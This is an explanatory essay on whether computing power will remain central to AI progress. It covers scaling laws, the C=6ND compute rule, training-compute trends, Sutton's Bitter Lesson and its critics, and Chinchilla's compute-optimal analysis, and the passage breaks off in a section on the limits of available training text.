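# Will computing power remain a key input to capable machine learning systems?

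## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Machine learning systems learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. They need a great deal of compute, and the largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on the claim that capable systems will keep needing large and growing amounts of compute.

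Forecasters lean on compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) names three drivers of progress (better algorithms, data and compute) and observes that only compute is easy to quantify, though that is no reason to think it matters most. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) called compute "astonishingly regular over time". When an input follows a regular trend and has a known link to capability, forecasters can extrapolate the trend to predict capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reasons this way about chips. The leading laboratories have been growing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a large share of the total, chip production will limit their growth. Epoch AI expects that this could slow the improvement of models too, which follows only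 if capability depends on compute.

### Three readings of the claim

"Compute will remain a key input" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

1. The fixed-methods reading: with methods held fixed, more compute gives better systems.
2. The leadership reading: even as methods improve, the most capable systems come from the developers with more compute.
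3. The total-use reading: better methods do not reduce the total amount of compute that the world uses.

It would count against the fixed-methods reading if a developer trained the same kind of model by the same recipe with a hundred times the compute and the model came out no better. A handful of tasks on which larger language models do worse, such as those in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023), would not overturn the general tendency. The developer would also have to use the compute sensibly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found diminishing returns when either the model or the dataset grows while the other stays the same size, so a plateau caused by growing only one would not refute the reading.

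The leadership reading would be in doubt if a developer with much less compute built the best system and stayed in front, using its own methods rather than distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model). OpenAI's president more or less endorses this reading in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, where he suggests that the laboratory with the most compute will win in the end, provided that models keep improving fast and roughly in step across laboratories. He has a stake in this view, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI the highest median estimate of any frontier developer at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Anthropic is a natural test case because its estimate is well below OpenAI's.

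It matters which quantity we compare, though. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* This counts against the claim that the biggest pretraining run always produces the best model, but much less against the claim that the developer with the most compute overall has the best model, since OpenAI could use the difference for other stages of training or for research.

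Evidence that a better method led the world to use less compute than it would have used without it would count against the total-use reading. Such evidence is hard to get, because total use can rise for unrelated reasons even when the method reduces it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that "when the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing". This may well be right, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells that work.

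One reading of the claim can be true while another is false. If a small laboratory matched the best models with a hundredth of the compute and kept its method secret, the leadership reading would immediately be false. The fixed-methods reading would still be true as long as the laboratory's own model would improve with more compute, and the reading about total use would depend on what everyone did next. If a method reached the frontier on a laptop and gained nothing from a data centre, both the fixed-methods and leadership readings would be false.

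### How developers build and run a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software compares these probabilities with the token that came next, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer tracks progress using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the software adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score.

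*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's intelligence and later techniques as ways of eliciting it. Pachocki acknowledges that this account is incomplete, because letting a model reason at length before it answers drastically raises its capabilities without lowering its loss.

Developers spend compute on three things:

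- Training compute is the FLOP that go into one finished model, in pretraining and the later stages.
- Experiment compute is the FLOP that go into trial runs and research that never become the released model.
- Inference compute is the FLOP that go into running a trained model, including any long reasoning before an answer.

Final training runs account for a fairly small part of compute spending, although public discussion tends to focus on training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. These are shares of dollars spent, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. The estimates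 also cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

The division matters because a new method can move compute from one use to another. A developer might run many more experiments to find a final training run that needs less compute, or train a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In both cases, measuring only the final training run would show a decrease, even if total compute had not fallen.

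### Counting training compute: C = 6ND

For language models, a rule of thumb gives training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction (the forward pass), the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Working out how the parameters should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, 4N, because each layer needs two rounds of multiplication, one to find the changes to its own parameters and one to pass the error signal back to the previous layer. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens. OpenAI had already used the same factors for image-recognition networks in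 2018, counting two FLOP per multiply-and-add and multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward passes.

Chinchilla makes a convenient example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained this model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues chose those numbers to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, about an eighth below the 5.76 × 10²³ they report. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately leave out some smaller terms, such as computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The error hardly matters when comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or a thousand, and the survey *Agentic Large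 Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule.

The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these models, N should count only that fraction. Reinforcement learning compute needs to be counted separately, because the model must generate its attempts before anyone can score them.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for Chinchilla. Chinchilla would therefore have to process 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before running it had used as much compute as training it, and a popular product can process that many.

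### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chinchilla and Gopher had the same compute budget, but Chinchilla was clearly the better model. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, more than seven points above Gopher. The main change was how the developers divided the budget between model size and data. So method matters as well as compute, and comparing them requires a common scale.

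Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has described much the same idea to investors as a "compute multiplier". Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers can be combined. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

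Suppose that in the base year a developer trains its best model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the next few years, its researchers find one improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 and another with a gain of 2.5. If the two don't overlap, they multiply to a gain of 10. The developer also buys more chips and trains its next model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the base-year figure. Better methods account for a factor of 10 and additional compute for a factor of 5.

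Progress came mostly from algorithms, which account for 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for factors that multiply. Compute was also essential. Without the extra chips, effective compute would have been 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of what the developer got. These findings are compatible because the first divides credit for past growth, while the second concerns what would happen if one factor were missing.

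Sources differ on how much AI progress comes from scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes progress as "dominated by scale". An employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research came from compute efficiency rather than absolute compute. OpenAI credits the steep fall in its models' loss during 2026 mostly to long-term "research and compute investments", without separating the two.

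This multiplication leaves out two complications. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so some of the factor of 10 may itself have required a lot of compute. The size of a gain can also vary with scale. A method that gives a factor of 2 at 10²¹ FLOP and a factor of 10 at 10²⁵ is a scale-dependent improvement, and the developers with the most compute benefit most from it. Such improvements would favour the leadership reading. But Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that the computational advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models become very large.

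### The growth of training compute

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. But Lyzhov, in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier pace would have produced about ten.

Sevilla and colleagues then assembled 123 milestone systems, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's analysis, and found slower and steadier growth. They attribute the disagreement between the earlier estimates to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. In their data, a group of very large models from big companies separates from the rest around the end of 2015, although they are not confident in that distinction.

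| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older headline results | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| OpenAI | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
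| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The latest figure, from November 2026, is growth of 5 times a year and about 10,000 times in total since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5 times a year, which together give roughly the observed rate. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

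This record proves less than the steepness of the curve suggests. It shows that developers chose to use more compute, but not what they would have built with less, because the milestone systems have no comparison group. OpenAI itself listed several notable results from the same period that had needed only modest compute. The record is most directly relevant to the total-use reading, and only to the part about training. Methods kept improving during these years, but developers did not use the improvements to make their largest training runs smaller.

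Many of the underlying numbers are also guesses, because developers rarely publish them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) describes the exact figures for most frontier models as "often proprietary". It already listed Grok 4 as the largest run in September 2025, so the largest publicly known run did not change for ten months, while the trend implied roughly a fourfold rise. Secrecy could explain this as easily as a real pause. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that, for older systems, researchers sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of publication and assume how much of its capacity was used.

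Where developers of recent language models disclose too little even for that, Epoch AI has estimated training compute from benchmark scores. This is reasonable for compiling a list of large models, but those entries can't be used to test whether capability depends on compute, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from their capability.

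## The historical record in chess, Go, vision and language

The best-known historical argument that compute drives progress in AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton claimed that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation were the most effective, "and by a large margin".

Sutton explains this by the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have today's computers, and on a fixed computer one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but some years later much more computation is available and the program can't make good use of it, partly because the built-in knowledge has made it complicated. He names two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows: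 search, which looks ahead through possible actions, and learning.

Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that researchers had picked out. Sutton predicts that building in "how we think we think" will keep failing in the long run, and that breakthroughs will come from scaling up search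 and learning.

Sutton's claim is about methods, and it doesn't correspond exactly to any of the three readings. The cheap computation he describes is available to everyone, so his argument doesn't imply that the richest laboratory will lead. He also thinks hand-built programs plateau however much compute they get, which implies that the fixed-methods reading is false for some methods.

### Chess and Go

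Chess has the longest record, and its Elo ratings make progress easy to measure. A player with a 100-point lead should win nearly two games in three. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected existing data on games, logic problems, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained about fifty Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for about half of this, though she calls the estimates very noisy.

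*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems at first to give compute much more of the credit. It fits a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power in five fields.

| Field | Data points | Change with 10 times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
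| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The last column can't be read as the share of progress that compute caused, because compute is the only explanatory variable in these regressions. In chess, compute grew steadily for sixty years while programmers were also getting better at their work, and anything that improved in step with compute counts towards the 88%. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this when they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their evidence for causation comes from engineers' own experiments, such as tests in which US weather forecasters let a calculation run for longer, and from the huge sums that owners paid for bigger machines. This is good evidence for the fixed-methods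 reading, but it doesn't show how much of past progress came from compute.

Programs that moved to a faster machine give a better estimate of hardware's effect. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association switched its tests to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and Grace reports an average gain of 120 points. A change of operating system also helped, so a tenfold increase in computing power added at most about 130 points. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, chess programs' computing power grew 38% a year and their ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Hardware accounts for about half of that rise at 130 points per tenfold increase, or about three-quarters at the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers expected. The 130-point figure probably understates the effect in earlier decades, since experiments with the chess program Belle in the 1970s found that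 searching deeper helps less as programs get stronger.

Better methods also replaced an enormous amount of chess hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program on a single 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached it by examining 200 million positions a second. Old programs also play much better on modern machines, so the fixed-methods reading holds for chess. The leadership reading fits only the years up to Deep Blue's victory. After that, the cost of chess computers fell while ratings kept rising, presumably because nobody had much reason to pay for a bigger machine once Kasparov had lost.

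In Go, by contrast, a better method gave developers a reason to buy more computing power, as the total-use reading would predict. Programs improved sharply after 2006 thanks to a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it. A program can use almost any amount of computing power for this, though Grace reports tests in which each doubling added fewer Elo points than the one before. In 2008 MoGo's developers ran it on supercomputers. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, on a rough count by Thompson and colleagues.

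### Image recognition

The turning point in vision came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition, a test of sorting photographs into categories. Their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for the other entrants. Grace quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, who had developed this type of network, calls it "a relatively well established method". LeCun attributes the win to a very efficient implementation on graphics chips (GPUs), a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. This is a very clear example of Sutton's mechanism, because the basic method had existed for years before hardware was fast enough to use it this well.

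Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used 1,058 papers from five areas of deep learning to measure how computation grew as performance improved. On ImageNet, the computation in one pass through the network grew with roughly the ninth power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error rate (95% confidence interval for the exponent, 7 to 13.9). Halving the error was therefore associated with about 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. When they measured computation by the capacity of the training hardware instead, the exponent was about 14.

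They argue that in theory the exponent could be as low as four. In the very flexible networks they consider, parameters have to grow in proportion to the data, so training compute (parameters times data, as in the 6ND rule) grows with the square of the data. At best, error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. Real networks needed compute to grow much faster than this, which leaves room for better methods.

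Thompson and colleagues found that compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Adding a time trend to represent better algorithms explained another 12% without weakening the link to compute. In this model, three years of algorithmic progress were worth about a tenfold increase in compute. They warn that the trend may apply less at the cutting edge, and that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute. Their results for object detection and two language tasks are hard to take literally. The exponent was around 50, which would mean that halving the error takes about a quadrillion times the compute. More likely, results in those areas had barely improved while hardware use rose sharply.

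The 2020 paper ends with a warning that progress along these lines would soon become unaffordable. But Grok 4's training run used about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla's did in 2022, so the limit was further away than the warning suggested, at least for language.

The worry about cost does weaken Sutton's argument, though, because he relies on computation getting cheaper, and much of the growth in computing power used for vision came from using more machines. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days in 2012. NoisyStudent, a leading image model of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, had slowed by then. In SciTechDaily's *Q&A*, the lead author Neil Thompson says that its gains were so large that, in many applications, other kinds of innovation won't make up for their loss. If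 developers have to keep raising their budgets to get more compute, Sutton has less reason to expect the pattern to continue.

### Hand-designed structure in the winning systems

Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still have convolution built in. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* that building in convolution is a serious problem for Sutton's thesis. He thinks a network that had to learn this ability from data would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's architecture and training regime, and they put knowledge into the labels on its training images. Brooks concludes that the human work has moved elsewhere and is as necessary as ever.

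The same objection applies to language models. Nearly all of them use attention, a mechanism that weights the other tokens in the text as the model processes each one. People designed attention, although it builds in far fewer assumptions about language than a grammar would.

I think Brooks is right about the facts, but some kinds of built-in knowledge cause much more trouble than others. A simulation by Thompson and colleagues in the 2020 paper illustrates this. They generated data that depended on 10 out of 1,000 possible factors. A model restricted to those 10 factors needed 15 examples to reach an accuracy that a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples to match. Adding a penalty on unnecessary factors reduced the larger model's requirement to 175 examples. An "expert" model with nine correct factors and one wrong one did well when data was scarce but then stopped improving, and the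 1,000-factor model with the penalty overtook it.

In the simulation, built-in knowledge led to a plateau when it left out something that mattered. Convolution has lasted because objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and more data won't contradict that. Sutton's lesson is probably too strong if it covers all human knowledge, but it is much more plausible for knowledge that is partly wrong. Researchers often can't tell whether their knowledge is partly wrong until someone tries a more general method with more compute.

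The rest of Brooks's reply is mostly about resources. He says that only very large companies can afford to train many of the networks, and that the computers in self-driving cars need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. He wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including energy and human ingenuity. These are good reasons to want methods that need less compute, but they aren't evidence that such methods would match the best systems. His complaint about large companies even comes close to the leadership reading.

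### Sutton on language models

Sutton doesn't see large language models as a success for the bitter lesson, even though they combine a general learning method with enormous amounts of compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, introduces him as thinking they are "a dead end". As Patel reconstructs the argument, language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture that learns continually. In a follow-up episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel tries to put Sutton's case as strongly as he can, adding in his own words that the models use compute inefficiently and depend on human data that can't scale.

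The disagreement is partly about whether text written by people counts as built-in human knowledge. If it does, language models go against the lesson. But Sutton's essay counts speech recognition as a success even though those systems learned from "huge training sets", so it is not obvious why learning from text should be different. Patel, quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares human text to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable either but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end.

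If Sutton is right, more compute would eventually stop improving today's kind of language model, which would limit the fixed-methods reading. But compute wouldn't necessarily matter less, because by the logic of his own essay, whatever replaced these models would still depend on learning at scale.

### Selection and the next method

Sutton picked his four cases after he knew how they had turned out. He doesn't count the methods that used a lot of computing power and failed, or the tasks where built-in knowledge continued to work better. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues mentioned one such task, recognising known objects such as vehicles, where methods that used engineering and physics knowledge were outperforming deep learning.

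This kind of selection can affect how fast progress appears to be. Grace found that programs for solving logic problems improved by 5–15% a year in competitions, but significantly faster in surveys that chose their problems afterwards. She recommends relying more on tests planned before the results were known. Thompson and Sherry (2022) similarly complain in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that bold claims in research on algorithms often rested on poor data or a narrow set of problems. They went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers to get a broader sample.

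Some studies have tried to check Sutton's claim more systematically. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* cites a review of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. That tells us more about what researchers chose to do than about whether it worked. The article also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilising training beat specialised ones across a variety of environments. These are more informative, but they don't test the effect of more compute.

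Sutton's cases aren't independent either. Three of the four involve neural networks, and all four benefited from the same fall in chip prices. I would treat them as good evidence that the pattern has recurred across several fields, but as weak evidence about how often it fails. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for what range of problems the lesson holds, which we can't determine from a list of successes.

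Researchers also can't tell from the pattern which general method to back. Frank Rosenblatt wrote in 1960 that larger neural networks would soon overwhelm a conventional computer, and researchers later dropped much of this work because they lacked the computing power. Someone who accepted Sutton's lesson in 1970 would have waited about forty years to learn that it applied to neural networks.

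## Controlled experiments on pretraining

Researchers can isolate the effect of compute by training many models with the same method and changing only the scale. The history of chess, Go and vision doesn't isolate it, because methods improved along with compute. Pretraining suits these experiments because the loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly. The results are the most direct evidence on the fixed-methods reading.

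Researchers choose an architecture, a dataset and training settings, then train up to a few hundred fairly small models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They plot the final losses against compute and fit a curve, usually a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. Then they extend the curve to a much larger budget and, if they can afford it, train a model at that budget to check the prediction. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) also covers similar curves for image models, machine translation, reinforcement learning and recommendation systems.

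### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the split between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors didn't limit performance. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The team saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

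A developer with more compute must decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. For ten times the compute, their results imply a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. Most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different answer after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

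- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget did worse, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods suggested that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times as large and trained on roughly three times as much text.

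They tested this by training Chinchilla on Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets. Their curves implied that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. Besides its higher MMLU score, Chinchilla beat Gopher on all but four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, which had used about 1.5 times as much compute by the 6ND rule. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimiser and tokeniser, and these were the only two comparable runs at that scale. But the split recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues also did better than Kaplan's in a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, where both models had the same training settings.

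Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best when the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for most of their models and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that trends from small models differ somewhat from those at larger scales. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a result close to Kaplan's law, obtained by copying the original batch size, warm-up and schedule and excluding the output layer from the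 parameter count.

Seemingly minor settings can therefore greatly change the recommended split. Both teams still found that the loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and they disagreed only about how to allocate it.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

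### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Compute can reduce only the last two terms, which together are the reducible loss.

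Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The two reducible terms therefore stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. Since N times D grows in line with C, N must grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting either of these back into its term gives:

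L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^((a+b)/(ab)) times as much compute, where a and b are the scaling-law exponents for model size and training data. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, this is about 91 times as much.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 data points recovered from the colours in one of the original graphs. They concluded that the fitting software had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

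| Constants | a | b | Reducible loss falls as | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | C^−0.154 | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | C^−0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | C^−0.178 | 49 times |

The same exponents also determine how fast model size (N) should grow with compute (C), so they can be checked against the rest of the experiment. In the re-fit, N grows as C^0.51, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 that Hoffmann and colleagues got from their other two methods, while their own formula gives 0.46. The lower figure of about 50 times is therefore probably better, although moving both exponents by one standard error can put it anywhere from 40 to 60.

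Returns to compute in pretraining are therefore predictable but steeply diminishing. In the re-fit, a model with Chinchilla's size and data has a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor E and about 0.15 is reducible. Halving the reducible loss would take 49 times the compute and lower the total to about 1.90. The model's uncertainty about the next token would then be equivalent to choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens, down from 7.2. Halving the reducible loss a second time would take about 2,400 times the original compute. If compute for the largest runs keeps growing at its recent rate of five times a year, each halving takes about two and a half years.

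A developer that used the same method as a rival but ten times as much compute would reach a reducible loss about a third lower. A rival with a better method might be able to overcome this advantage. These experiments hold the method fixed, so they support the leadership reading only where developers' methods are about equally good.

The formula is also an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their data that a pure power law doesn't have. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula with one in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, the alternative was more accurate both inside and outside the range used for fitting. Any prediction several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments depends partly on which formula the researcher chose.

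### Why the loss follows a power law

Researchers don't agree on why the curves have this shape. The answer affects whether a better method could make returns diminish more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues take a value of one half for both exponents from theory about simpler cases. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute.

According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the mainstream view is that the power law comes from the data. Suppose language contains a huge number of separate patterns, and the k-th most common one matters in proportion to 1/k^(1+a). Once a model has learned the n most common patterns, the total contribution of those it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. Each further improvement comes from rarer patterns and is smaller. Real text has regularities of this kind, such as Zipf's law, under which the second most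 common word appears about half as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law and derives a power law for the loss in a series of theorems.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made this idea more testable in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. They used only these two measurements to predict how fast the loss would fall with more data. The predictions closely matched the results of training two kinds of model on two text collections, TinyStories and WikiText. The match is impressive because they had no free parameters to adjust, but both collections are tiny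 compared with the data used to train frontier models.

The other view is that the power law comes from a generic feature of how these networks learn and would appear even if the data had no such structure. *Neural Scaling Universality* hypothesizes that changing the details of the architecture or data alters A and B but not the exponents.

Both theories suggest that escaping diminishing returns would be hard. A new method that halved A and B would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 49 at any scale, but halving the reducible loss again would still take about 49 times as much compute. To make returns diminish more slowly, researchers would need to change an exponent. If the exponents come from the data, researchers would probably have to change what the model learns from, not just its architecture. If the exponents come from a generic mechanism, researchers would need a kind of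 learner that the mechanism doesn't apply to.

Neither theory rules this out, though. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and optimiser, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of the formulas that researchers fit. Answering the question requires experiments that run old and new methods at several scales.

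### Running out of text

The halving calculation assumes an unlimited supply of new text. By the re-fit, a run with 850 times Chinchilla's compute, about the size of Grok 4's, would ideally train on 27 times as much data as Chinchilla, or nearly 40 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If that continues, developers will increasingly lack enough new text to use all their compute on.

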